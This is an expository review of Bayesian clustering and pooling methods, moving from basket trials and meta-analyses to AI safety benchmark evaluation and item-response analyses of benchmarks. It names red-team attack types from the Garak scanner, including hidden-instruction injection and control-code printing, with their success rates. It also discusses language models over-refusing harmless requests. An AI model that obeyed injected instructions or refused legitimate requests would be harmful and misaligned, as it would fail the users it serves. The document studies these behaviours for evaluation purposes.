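In *Mixture of Finite Mixtures Model for Basket Trial*, Junxian Geng and Guanyu Hu tested their two-step method on simulated basket trials, where the true response rates are known. The method clusters the cohorts with a mixture of finite mixtures, then fits a hierarchical model within each cluster. They ran 500 trials per scenario, each with ten cohorts of 20 or 30 patients.

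The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of the estimated response rates, in percentage points. The no-pooling column comes from the binomial formula, and the other two columns come from the simulations.

| True response rates | Patients per cohort | No pooling | Ordinary hierarchical | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten 40% | 20 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| | 30 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
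| Five 20%, five 60% | 20 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| | 30 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Five 20%, five 50% | 20 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| | 30 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Three 10%, three 40%, four 70% | 20 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| | 30 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

When all the cohorts respond alike, both kinds of pooling roughly halve the error, and clustering is almost as accurate as the ordinary model. Clustering has a clear advantage when there are two groups 40 points apart, especially with 30 patients per cohort. With three groups and 20 patients per cohort, it is worse than not pooling. The method found 2.7 clusters on average there, so it must often have merged two of the three groups.

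Geng and Hu also reanalysed a well-known trial of the drug vemurafenib in 84 patients, all with the same type of mutation. The patients were in six groups, divided by disease and treatment, and the method sorted these groups into two clusters. In the first cluster, 16 of 40 patients responded: 2 of 7 with anaplastic thyroid cancer, 6 of 14 with rare blood-cell diseases, and 8 of 19 with lung cancer. In the second, 2 of 44 responded: 1 of 8 with bile duct cancer, 1 of 26 with colorectal cancer, and 0 of 10 with colorectal cancer who also received a second drug.

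Clustering changed the estimates for the smallest cohorts most. The estimated response rate was 31.8% in thyroid cancer, compared with 26.7% under the ordinary hierarchical model, and 12.6% in bile duct cancer, compared with 16.2%. Precision hardly improved, and the interval for thyroid cancer, 7% to 62%, was slightly wider than under the ordinary model.

The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the grouping, as they do in any method that fixes the clusters first. If the other five cohorts stay in their clusters, one step of the Gibbs sampler for a Dirichlet process mixture (α = 1, flat base distribution) puts thyroid cancer in the responsive cluster with probability 58%, in the unresponsive one with 26%, and in a cluster of its own with 16%. The same step puts bile duct cancer in the unresponsive cluster with probability 55% and in the responsive one with 33%. The counts therefore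 give only weak evidence about whether the drug works in these two cohorts.

### An independent comparison

*Bayesian cluster hierarchical model for subgroup borrowing in the design and analysis* (Chen and Lee, 2020) uses a Dirichlet process mixture to estimate the probability that each pair of cohorts belongs to the same cluster. That probability then controls how strongly a hierarchical model borrows between the two cohorts. Chen and Lee report a lower average squared error than separate analyses. When the drug's effect differs between cohorts, they also report a lower error than ordinary hierarchical models.

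People who propose a method usually test it in situations that suit it, so independent tests carry more weight. *Response Rate Estimation in Single-Stage Basket Trials* (Daletzakis, van den Bor and colleagues, 2025) compared Chen and Lee's design with six other Bayesian methods and with the raw response rates. The simulations covered 25 scenarios, with six cohorts of 10 to 100 patients each. The ordinary hierarchical model was best when all the cohorts had the same response rate, but no method was consistently best when the rates differed. When they differed widely, the raw rates did at least as well as the Bayesian estimates. With 100 patients per cohort, most methods gave nearly the same estimates.

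Chen and Lee's design did well on squared error in the mixed scenarios, but its estimates were biased toward zero when the average true rate was below 50% and toward one when it was above 50%. Failure rates are usually well below 50%, so an evaluator who used this design could underestimate them.

The design's default settings also show why copying a value of α from one model to another is unsafe. The default α is 10⁻⁶⁰, which in the binomial model used for A, B and C (2, 3 and 15 failures in 50) would force all three results into one cluster. Chen and Lee's clustering step still finds separate groups, presumably because a second setting, a variance of 0.001, requires the rates in a cluster to be very similar. Daletzakis and colleagues had trouble reproducing several of the methods they tested, and in some cases the published code did not match the paper.

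### False positives and power

A basket trial's organisers need accurate estimates, but they also have to decide in which cancers to continue testing the drug. A false positive is a decision to continue testing in a cancer where the drug doesn't work, and power is the chance of continuing in one where it does.

Consider a trial with six baskets of 20 patients. The drug is useless in a cancer where 10% respond and promising where 30% respond. The organisers continue if the posterior probability that the response rate exceeds 10% is above 95%. Suppose 6 of 20 patients have responded in each of the other five baskets. The sixth basket then needs the following number of responses:

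| Method | Responses needed | False-positive rate (true rate 10%) | Power (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 5 | 4% | 76% |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 3 | 32% | 96% |
| Ordinary hierarchical model | 2 | 61% | 99% |

The Dirichlet process mixture here has α = 1 and a flat base distribution, with the other five baskets in one cluster. The hierarchical model has a Beta population with a mean of 30% and a weight of 20 patients. Clustering roughly halves the hierarchical model's false-positive rate, but the rate is still far above the 4% without pooling. With 3 responses in 20 patients, the sixth basket still has an 89% probability of sharing the others' rate, so it takes more than 20 patients to show that a cancer with a 10% response rate does not belong with five that have a 30% rate.

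If the organisers require a probability of 99.8% instead of 95%, the Dirichlet process mixture needs 5 responses, and its false-positive rate and power both return to their values without pooling. Given the other baskets' results, any sensible method amounts to requiring a minimum number of responses in the sixth, and lowering that minimum raises both power and the false-positive rate. Borrowing is worthwhile if the organisers already have good reason, from evidence other than the response counts, to think that a drug that works in five cancers will work in the sixth.

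Larger simulations show the same trade-off. Jin, Riviere and colleagues (2020) found in *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* that methods that borrow information between cancers have much more power than separate analyses when at least three of six cancers respond. They also warn that the ordinary hierarchical model can greatly increase false positives when only some cancers respond. Their own model, which borrows more between cancers with similar results, had about as much power as its flexible competitors and fewer false positives in some scenarios.

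Another way to limit the damage is to cap the borrowing. In *A Bayesian Basket Trial Design Using Local Power Prior*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2023) let a basket borrow at most a fixed multiple of its own sample size. With a multiple of 1, a basket of 25 patients can borrow the equivalent of at most 25 more, however well the other baskets agree. They also block borrowing between baskets whose observed rates differ by more than a chosen amount.

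One of their examples shows why the block is useful. Five baskets of 25 patients each have 2, 9, 11, 13 and 20 responses. A standard procedure that chooses all of a basket's borrowing weights at once assigns the middle basket full borrowing from every other basket, including the ones with 2 and 20 responses. Together those two have 22 responses in 50 patients, which is 44%, the same rate as in the middle basket. A model based on partitions avoids this mistake because every member of a cluster has to fit the cluster's rate. But high and low results can cancel out in the same way whenever someone compares one result with an average of several others.

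### Simulated meta-analyses

A meta-analysis usually has more results than a basket trial, and each result usually comes from more patients. *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random effects normality assumption* (Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) found 24 alternatives in the medical literature to the usual normal distribution of study effects. It compared 15 models, several of them with Dirichlet process priors, in 22 scenarios with 1,000 simulated meta-analyses each. Every meta-analysis had 14 or 26 studies, with 50 to 500 patients in each arm. The true effects came from a normal distribution, a skewed distribution, or a mixture of two normal distributions.

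The Dirichlet process priors helped when the true effects formed two distinct groups. In the two scenarios with the clearest separation, they gave the least biased estimates for individual studies. In four of the six mixture scenarios, their intervals for the average effect also came closest to the intended 95% coverage.

In other cases the benefit mostly disappeared. The Dirichlet process models estimated the average effect with about the same bias as the ordinary normal model. When the true effects varied widely around one centre, whether normal or skewed, their estimates for individual studies were worse than those of the other models. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues used the version that assumes exactly equal effects within each cluster, which is poorly suited to effects that vary smoothly.

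In one of three simulated data sets examined more closely, all the effects came from a single normal distribution, but the model suggested between four and eight clusters. In another, the true groups were centred on 0 and 1. The model located these groups well, putting the main centres at −0.06 and 0.99, but it found three clusters instead of two, with two of them very close together. Some of its intervals for individual studies were also too narrow and missed the true effect.

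The sampler also failed to converge in most scenarios with low or moderate variation when the base distribution had a wide uniform prior on its spread. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues thought the small number of studies might be the cause, although 14 or 26 is more than most safety evaluations have. They concluded that the standard normal model was no worse than the complicated ones in most scenarios. They also stressed that no model estimated the average effect well when the studies differed a lot, and recommended investigating why they differed.

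### What carries over to AI evaluation?

The same statistics apply to safety evaluations, because a patient's response and a failure on a prompt are both yes-or-no outcomes. A clustering model should therefore help when failure rates fall into two widely separated groups, and do poorly with three groups, a smooth range of rates, or very small samples. Daletzakis and colleagues recommend simulating a trial before running it. Simulating an evaluation in the same way, with its actual sample sizes and plausible failure rates, would show which case applies.

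The false-positive problem also applies to AI safety evaluations, where the stakes are higher. Low failure rates on five benchmarks can make a model look safe on a sixth when it is not, just as responses in five cancers can make a treatment look promising for a sixth when it is useless there. A cap on how much each benchmark's estimate borrows from the others would limit this and would be easy to explain to someone who has to approve the model.

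AI evaluators usually lack the common ground that medical researchers have before they compare any rates. In a basket trial, one protocol covers every cohort, and the shared mutation is a biological reason to expect similar effects. The outcome is also nearly the same across cohorts. A response typically means that a tumour has shrunk by more than a set amount, such as 30%, although doctors use different criteria for brain tumours. Even very broad medical syntheses keep the outcome fixed. *Clustering and Meta-Analysis Using a Mixture of Dependent Linear Tail-Free Priors* (Flores and Müller, 2024) uses a Dirichlet process mixture to group 25 immunotherapy studies. The studies differ in tumour, drug and genetic marker, but they all measured the time until the disease progressed or the patient died.

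The COVID-19 studies had less in common and are closer to the situation in AI evaluation. They used different definitions and selected patients in different ways, and the model found clusters that nobody could explain. The review *Proportion of asymptomatic infection among COVID-19 positive persons and their transmission potential* instead judged similarity from the studies' methods, before combining any rates. It combined studies only if at least three covered the same population and were similar enough in design and inclusion criteria.

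Medical researchers also keep different outcomes separate, even in the same patients. For example, the two-outcome model by Cao and colleagues gives toxicity and efficacy separate treatment effects. If 30% of patients responded to a drug and 30% had a serious side effect, the merging Bayes factor would favour a shared rate, but doctors would not put the two results in one cluster.

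## Has anyone used this kind of clustering on AI evaluations?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Dirichlet process mixture that groups failure rates across safety benchmarks, or across tests and live deployment. The closest work clusters smaller units. *Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2026) uses a relative of the Dirichlet process mixture to sort a language model's outputs into kinds of harm. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) groups prompts that mean nearly the same thing. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits a mixture with at most four components to the success rates of single tasks.

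| Model | What it clusters | What members of a cluster share | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Single outputs | A distribution of harm scores | Up to a limit $K$ |
| Llewellyn and colleagues | Prompts within a benchmark | One success rate | Unknown, averaged over |
| Tironi and colleagues | Tasks within a benchmark | A Beta distribution of success rates | One to four, then treated as known |
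| The model for A, B and C | Whole results | One failure rate | Unknown, averaged over |

Other Bayesian work on AI evaluation mostly doesn't use clusters. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives every prompt its own Beta posterior, so it doesn't pool between prompts. Luettgau and colleagues pool within groups that the analyst defines. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an ordinary hierarchical model with one centre per domain, but with a range of prior settings rather than a single one. An evaluator could likewise try a range of values for α and report the resulting range of co-clustering probabilities.

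### Kinds of harm in one model's outputs

Evaluators usually test a language model with one combination of decoding settings, which control how it picks each word. Temperature sets how random the choice is, top-p restricts it to the most probable words, and a repetition penalty discourages repeats. Long argues that an average harm score for one combination can hide rare but severe outputs, and that combinations with the same average can differ a lot in their worst outputs.

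In Long's model every output belongs to one of $K$ modes, and each mode has its own distribution of harm scores. The probability of each mode depends on the decoding settings $x$, the prompt $p$ and the stakeholder $s$, meaning a type of user with particular interests and tolerance for harm:

$$v_k(x,p,s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g_k(x,p,s)}}, \qquad \pi_k(x,p,s) = v_k\prod_{h<k}(1-v_h).$$

This is also stick-breaking, but each fraction $v_k$ comes from a regression instead of a random Beta(1, α) draw. The function $g_k$ is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and settings, plus a term for the stakeholder. Statisticians call this kind of model "dependent" because the distributions at different settings mix the same modes in different proportions.

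Suppose three modes have average harm scores of 0.02, 0.3 and 0.9. If $g_1 = 2$ and $g_2 = 1$ at a low temperature, the first mode takes 0.88 of the stick, the second takes 0.73 of what is left, and the third takes the rest, so their probabilities are 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03. If both values fall to zero at a high temperature, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the average harm rises from 0.07 to 0.31. Even at the low temperature, the worst 5% of outputs have an average score of about 0.68. Long recommends reporting this kind of tail average, known as conditional value at risk, along with the mean.

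Long's equations include $K$, the number of components, but no concentration parameter α. How fast the stick runs out depends on the regression weights and their priors, so the effects of α worked out for A, B and C don't apply directly.

Yes-or-no outcomes are also a poor fit for this design. The model for A, B and C puts all 50 trials of a result in the same cluster, whereas Long assigns each output to a cluster separately. If harm is scored on a scale, two modes can appear as two peaks in a histogram. If each output either fails or doesn't, one prompt at one setting gives only an overall failure rate. A rate of 10% could come from a single mode that fails a tenth of the time, or from a harmless mode mixed with one that always fails. We can distinguish these only by using changes in the rate across prompts and settings, together with the assumed form of the regression.

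Long tested the mixture model in two studies. One used synthetic data with two settings, temperature and top-p, and three true modes of harm whose proportions rose and fell in waves as the settings changed. Long compared it with a quantile regression forest, a Gaussian process (a smooth-curve model) and a beta-binomial model. The Gaussian process followed the smooth trends but missed the separate modes and often underestimated the worst outcomes. Long reports that the mixture model recovered the set of near-safest settings and gave well-calibrated intervals. The test suited the mixture model because the data came from a three-mode mixture.

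The other study used an open language model such as Llama-2, with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and BOLD, two public collections for measuring toxicity and bias in generated text. Long generated ten outputs per prompt over a grid of temperature, top-p and repetition penalty, scored them with an automatic toxicity detector, and corrected the scores using a small set of human ratings. Three simulated stakeholder groups differed in their prompts, usual settings and strictness. Average toxicity was low at many settings, but the tail average and the gap between demographic groups rose sharply at high temperature and low top-p. The strictest group had fewer acceptable settings than the most lenient one. Long fitted the simulated strictness to ratings by human annotators, and presents the simulation as a sensitivity analysis, not a replacement for asking people.

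The only performance figures are a 40% cut in the number of evaluations in the synthetic study and a 30% cut in the Llama-2 study. Both measure the active sampling step, in which a separate model chooses which settings to test next, so neither shows how accurate the mixture is. Long also doesn't report whether the two prompt collections produced the same modes in the same proportions. That comparison would have been useful for pooling benchmarks, because two collections can have the same average harm while one produces frequent mild insults and the other rare threats.

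### Prompts that mean nearly the same thing

The binomial formula treats the trials behind a result as independent, but benchmark prompts often aren't. People who write adversarial prompts tend to find one weakness and then write many variations on it. Llewellyn and colleagues converted the prompts of 15 benchmarks, or parts of benchmarks, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They computed the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for points scattered evenly at random and near 1 for strongly clustered ones. It ranged from 0.61 for copyright prompts in the safety benchmark HarmBench to 0.90 for a set of world-history questions. The lower values are weak evidence of separate clusters, since a single dense cloud of points would also score above 0.5.

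Their model works as follows:

1. Draw a number of clusters from a prior centred on about half the number of prompts.
2. Merge the prompts that are closest in meaning until that many clusters remain.
3. Give each cluster one success rate with a flat prior.
4. Weight this grouping by the probability of the observed counts under it.
5. Average the rates of the clusters, counting every cluster equally.
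6. Repeat many times and combine the answers using the weights.

A success here is a successful attack on the model, so it is a failure in the sense used for A, B and C. The probability in step 4 is the same one that a Dirichlet process mixture uses with a flat base distribution. The mixture allows every partition of the 36 prompts, about 4 × 10³⁰ in total, whereas merging by meaning produces only 36 of them, one for each possible number of clusters. The counts therefore determine only how far the merging goes, in an order already fixed by the prompts' meanings.

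Step 5 can change the headline figure a great deal. For example, a benchmark might have ten prompts, eight of them rewordings of one attack that succeeds 90% of the time. The other two are different, unrelated attacks that each succeed 10% of the time. The raw average is 74%, but weighting the three attacks equally gives 37%. A model that clustered on counts alone would probably put the two unrelated prompts together because their rates match, and weighting the two resulting clusters equally would give 50%. Clustering by success rate is therefore the wrong way to count the different attacks in a benchmark.

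Llewellyn and colleagues tested four attacks from Garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, with 36 to 64 prompts each. They ran every prompt 25 times on two models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Both have 2.8 billion parameters, which makes them tiny by current standards. The table gives the mean absolute error of predictions for held-out prompts:

| Attack | Mamba, complete pooling | Mamba, clustered | Pythia, complete pooling | Pythia, clustered |
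|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing terminal control codes | 45.5 | 12.2 | 33.0 | 19.6 |
| Repeating a word forever | 22.0 | 13.8 | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a translation task | 22.5 | 21.7 | 22.8 | 18.2 |
| Writing code that needs non-existent packages | 8.4 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

The method cut error by between 4% and 73%, but these figures probably overstate how well it would predict a new kind of attack. Llewellyn and colleagues split each human-labelled group of prompts across the training and test sets, so most test prompts closely resembled prompts in the training data.

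The choice of grouping also affected which model looked safer. In the control-code test, the raw attack rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. Clustering by meaning changed them to 26% and 24%. When Llewellyn and colleagues used groups labelled by people, the estimates were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. The published intervals don't reflect this uncertainty about grouping, and some look too narrow even for a fixed grouping. With 58 prompts run 25 times each, a shared rate of 31% should have a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 33%, but the published one is 31% to 31%.

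They estimate that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. An error of this size could easily change a decision about pooling. Counts of 0 in 50 and 10 in 50 gave strong evidence against merging. If each set of 50 is really ten distinct prompts plus four near-copies of each, the evidence is closer to that from 0 in 10 and 2 in 10, which slightly favoured merging.

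Repeated runs can also make results look more precise than they are. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, modelled scores on the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for AI agents. Their model fitted the data much better when they added one parameter for variation beyond the binomial formula. The ranking of the agents barely changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

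Llewellyn and colleagues considered full Bayesian clustering, which would treat every prompt's cluster as unknown, but rejected it as over-parameterised for small samples. Their concern is reasonable, because with little data the prior would determine most of the assignments. They suggest two future extensions, a Bayesian clustering of the embeddings and letting success rates vary a little within a cluster.

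An evaluator could use both kinds of clustering. Grouping near-duplicates by meaning within A, B and C would give a more accurate count of trials for each, and a Dirichlet process mixture could then compare the three failure rates.

### A finite mixture for task success rates

Tironi and colleagues worked on a different problem, predicting what happens over many attempts from only a few. Suppose a model solves a task in all five attempts. Its raw success rate is 100%, which implies that it would also succeed 60 times in a row. But a model with a true success rate of 95% gets five out of five 77% of the time, and its chance of 60 straight successes is under 5%. If "success" means behaving safely, the raw rate would imply no unsafe behavior in 60 attempts, even though this model has more than a 95% chance of behaving unsafely at least once.

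To correct for this, they assume that the success rates of a benchmark's tasks come from a mixture of Beta distributions:

$$\theta_j \sim \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,\text{Beta}(a_h, b_h), \qquad y_j \sim \text{Binomial}(m_j, \theta_j).$$

They fit the mixture by maximum likelihood and calculate the quantities of interest from it. The data cover 104 groups, each with one model on one benchmark, and 80 recorded attempts per task. The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, when the method is given five attempts per task and predicts results for 60. The average covers errors on two measures: the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success averaged over every number of attempts up to 60.

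| Collection | Groups | Tasks per group | Raw success rates | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (contest mathematics) | 80 | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Math (more contest mathematics) | 20 | 30–53 | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 4 | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 |

The mixture's advantage comes from extrapolating to more attempts than were observed. For predictions up to the observed number, a standard unbiased formula is more accurate on all three collections. All the tasks test reasoning, so the study provides no evidence on safety benchmarks.

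Tironi and colleagues also applied the method to prompt wordings, treating each wording as they had treated a task. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they used 300 observed answers to estimate how accuracy varies across 100 wordings. Their typical error was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for another method that used only the answers. Methods that also used other information, such as embeddings, sometimes did better.

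### How does BIC differ from a Dirichlet process?

Tironi and colleagues choose the number of components, $H$, with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and charges for parameters. They pick the $H$ from one to four with the lowest value of

$$\text{BIC}(H) = -2\log L_H + (3H-1)\log J,$$

where $L_H$ is the highest likelihood that $H$ components can reach and $J$ is the number of tasks. Each extra component adds three parameters, so it has to make the data at least $J^{1.5}$ times as probable. That is a factor of about 164 for 30 tasks and 216,000 for 3,600.

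BIC chose a single component in 95% of the fits and never chose four. With one component, the model is the ordinary hierarchical model with a Beta population, so clustering contributed little to the gains. Even the large improvement on GPQA with five attempts per task came entirely from one-component fits. But with 35 or more attempts per task, three-quarters of the GPQA fits had at least two components.

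A Dirichlet process mixture has no maximum number of components, and it averages over groupings instead of selecting one. BIC selects a single grouping, and Tironi and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals treat it as certain. This is riskiest for borderline results such as the invented D, which could plausibly belong with B, with C or alone.

Tasks in the same Beta component have success rates drawn from the same distribution, rather than the identical rates that tasks in a cluster share under the basic Dirichlet process mixture. The components are closest to the clusters in the version of the Dirichlet process mixture that lets rates vary around a cluster mean.

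This finite mixture is hardly usable with very few results. With two components it has five parameters, but A, B and C supply only three counts. A Dirichlet process mixture still gives an answer with so few results because its priors add the information the data lack, but the answer then depends on those priors.

Both approaches are limited by the number of attempts per task. When every task has $m$ attempts, the distribution of counts depends only on the first $m$ moments of the population of success rates (the averages of $\theta$, $\theta^2$ and so on up to $\theta^m$). Populations that share those moments can't be told apart from the counts, however many tasks there are. Tironi and colleagues calculate that five attempts per task can identify at most two components.

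### Clusters from other methods and other fields

Some researchers have clustered tasks across benchmarks without using a Dirichlet process. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks by which language models fail them, and 86.7% of its clusters contain tasks from at least two benchmarks. The pattern of failures across many models is much more informative than a single failure rate, since two tasks can have the same rate even if entirely different models fail them. To check that the clusters were real, the researchers shuffled each model's passes and failures across tasks 1,000 times, and the original clusters fitted the shuffled data much worse. But they didn't recluster the shuffled data, and even clusters fitted to pure noise would fit that noise better than a shuffled copy of it. Reclustering after each shuffle would be a stricter test.

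*ProEval* (2026) clusters language models instead of tasks, to decide which models' past results should help predict a new model's score. It uses a finite mixture of normal distributions, again chosen by BIC, and does not borrow from past results when it finds fewer than three suitable models. That happened in 17 of 78 experiments, and leaving those out lowered the average error from 3.9 to 2.7 percentage points. Safety evaluators could similarly choose not to pool results when the evidence for a cluster is weak.

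*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) clusters safety benchmark prompts by meaning to find gaps and overlaps in coverage. The clustering doesn't use failure rates. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, looks for common factors behind scores on eight safety benchmarks, which also differs from grouping results with equal failure rates.

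Researchers outside AI evaluation currently use Dirichlet process mixtures for closely related problems. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) covers assessments in which human raters score people, and uses the mixture so that the people's underlying traits need not follow a normal distribution. This use requires a flexible distribution but doesn't require the mixture's groups to be correct. In economics, *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) addresses which of a policy's many estimated effects share one value. This is the same question as for A, B and C, but about treatment effects instead of failure rates.

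Engineers have the advantage that they can simulate machines with known faults. *Prognostics of Multisensor Systems with Unknown and Unlabeled Failure Modes* (2026) uses a Dirichlet process mixture to sort machines by how they break down, without labelled causes. In simulations with two, three and four kinds of breakdown, the recommended version found the right number every time. Another version put all the machines in one cluster in all three cases.

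## Can results from different safety benchmarks be pooled?

Suppose a language model complies with 4% of the harmful requests on one benchmark and refuses 4% of the harmless requests on another. A Dirichlet process mixture fitted to failure rates would merge these two results. With 1,000 trials on each benchmark, the Bayes factor in favor of merging is about 45. But the counts do not record that complying with a harmful request could help someone commit a crime, while refusing a harmless one mostly annoys the user.

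Even if the two rates are equal for one language model, they may differ for another. The next table gives invented failure counts out of 100 trials for four language models on three benchmarks.

| Language model | Plain harmful requests: complied | Disguised harmful requests: complied | Harmless requests: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 46 | 1 |

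For model 2 alone, the evidence favors merging the plain and harmless benchmarks by about 14 to 1, and favors keeping the plain and disguised ones separate by about 6 to 1. Comparing the columns across models suggests the opposite grouping, with plain and disguised together. Compliance with plain requests and compliance with disguised ones rise together from model to model, as expected if both benchmarks measure willingness to help with harm, while unnecessary refusals fall.

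We therefore can't tell from one language model's failure rates whether two benchmarks measure the same construct. We need results from many models, which several research groups collected in 2026.

### What do eight safety benchmarks have in common?

The largest of these studies is by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who gave 192 language models eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, the probability that language model $j$ responds safely to item $q$ is

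$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_q(x_j - b_q)}}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the model's ability, and $b_q$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination $a_q$ determines how sharply that chance rises with ability.

They fitted this formula to each of the eight benchmarks separately, so each language model received eight abilities. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every item, looking for a small number of underlying factors that could produce the observed correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. If all eight benchmarks measured a single property, safety, one factor should have fitted well, but its error was 0.32, and only values below 0.06 count as a close fit.

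The researchers chose three factors, although the evidence for the third is weaker. In a separate analysis of the individual items, adding a second dimension produced a large improvement, and adding a third produced about half as much. They are confident only that there are at least two dimensions.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | A language model acts as judge |
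| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model or a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

Model abilities estimated from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both contain harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model does well by answering them. Abilities estimated from it have correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with those from the other two. As in the invented table, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

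The factors match the scoring methods in the last column exactly, but they don't follow the benchmarks' stated purposes very closely. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, and they are spread over all three factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each benchmark only with its own method, so we can't tell from their data whether AdvBench and Health-ORSC share a trait or only a scoring method. They caution that the factor names summarise patterns in the data and are not necessarily validated constructs.

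### An average that cancels itself out

Suppose an evaluator averages HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, each scored so that higher is better. A language model that becomes stricter gains on the first two and loses on the third. The three pairwise correlations average −0.18. If the three scores have equal spread, the variance of their average is only about a quarter of what it would be if the OR-Bench-Hard scores were reversed, so most of the difference between language models cancels out.

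Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by checking how closely 25 well-chosen items reproduced the ranking of language models on the full composite score. For the plain average of the three benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks to 0.78 and the rank correlation to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same change raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random items. Across seven composites, the rankings were nearly always easier to reproduce when the component benchmarks agreed in direction.

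However, a coherent average may not be useful. With OR-Bench-Hard reversed, the composite measures strictness, so a language model that refuses everything would get the highest possible score. Most evaluators want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, but these two behaviors partly cancel out in the composite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that any combined score involves a choice about how to value the two, and they recommend reporting distinct abilities separately.

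### Safety benchmarks that track reasoning

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure something other than safety. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies a multidimensional form of item response theory to 100 open-weight language models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, of which ten are safety benchmarks and six are reasoning benchmarks. The method did not use these labels, but it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

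The table shows how five of the safety benchmarks correlate with each dimension. The sign of such a dimension is arbitrary, so the signs in the safety column are flipped here to make HarmBench's correlation positive.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Safety | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| StrongReject | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.84 | −0.16 |
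| XSTest | Refusal of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.21 | −0.89 |

BBQ and WMDP are both safety benchmarks, but better reasoning raises safety scores on BBQ and lowers them on WMDP. If a language model has the same failure rate on both, a mixture would pool two results that normally move in opposite directions.

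*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) found the same problem with BBQ in a different collection of 53 language models and 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

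More broadly, they found that a shared label is poor evidence that two benchmarks measure the same construct. Among benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues do not attribute this to flaws in the benchmarks' design, since a concept like bias may have several dimensions. An evaluator still could not justify pooling two such benchmarks just because both descriptions mention refusal.

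The number of dimensions also depends on which benchmarks the researchers include. Ai2 included reasoning benchmarks and found one safety dimension, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included none and found two or three. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks could reveal other dimensions. The language models it studied all date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Does HarmBench measure one construct?

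The same problem can arise within a single benchmark. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for one construct, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, in the data behind HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Four of the leaderboard's datasets seem to target this construct. The average pass rate is between 92% and 94% on three of them and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench. A mixture fitted to these rates would separate HarmBench from the other three, even though all four appear to share a target. Equal failure rates are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for datasets to measure the same construct.

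Almost every language model passed almost every item in the three easier datasets, so only HarmBench had enough variation to study. The researchers took results from 81 language models on 398 items, hid 20% of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and compared their predictions of the hidden responses. The best model with one dimension had a log-loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.322, while a model with separate dimensions for HarmBench's three types of item reached 0.258. This means the typical probability assigned to the actual response rose from about 72% to 77%.

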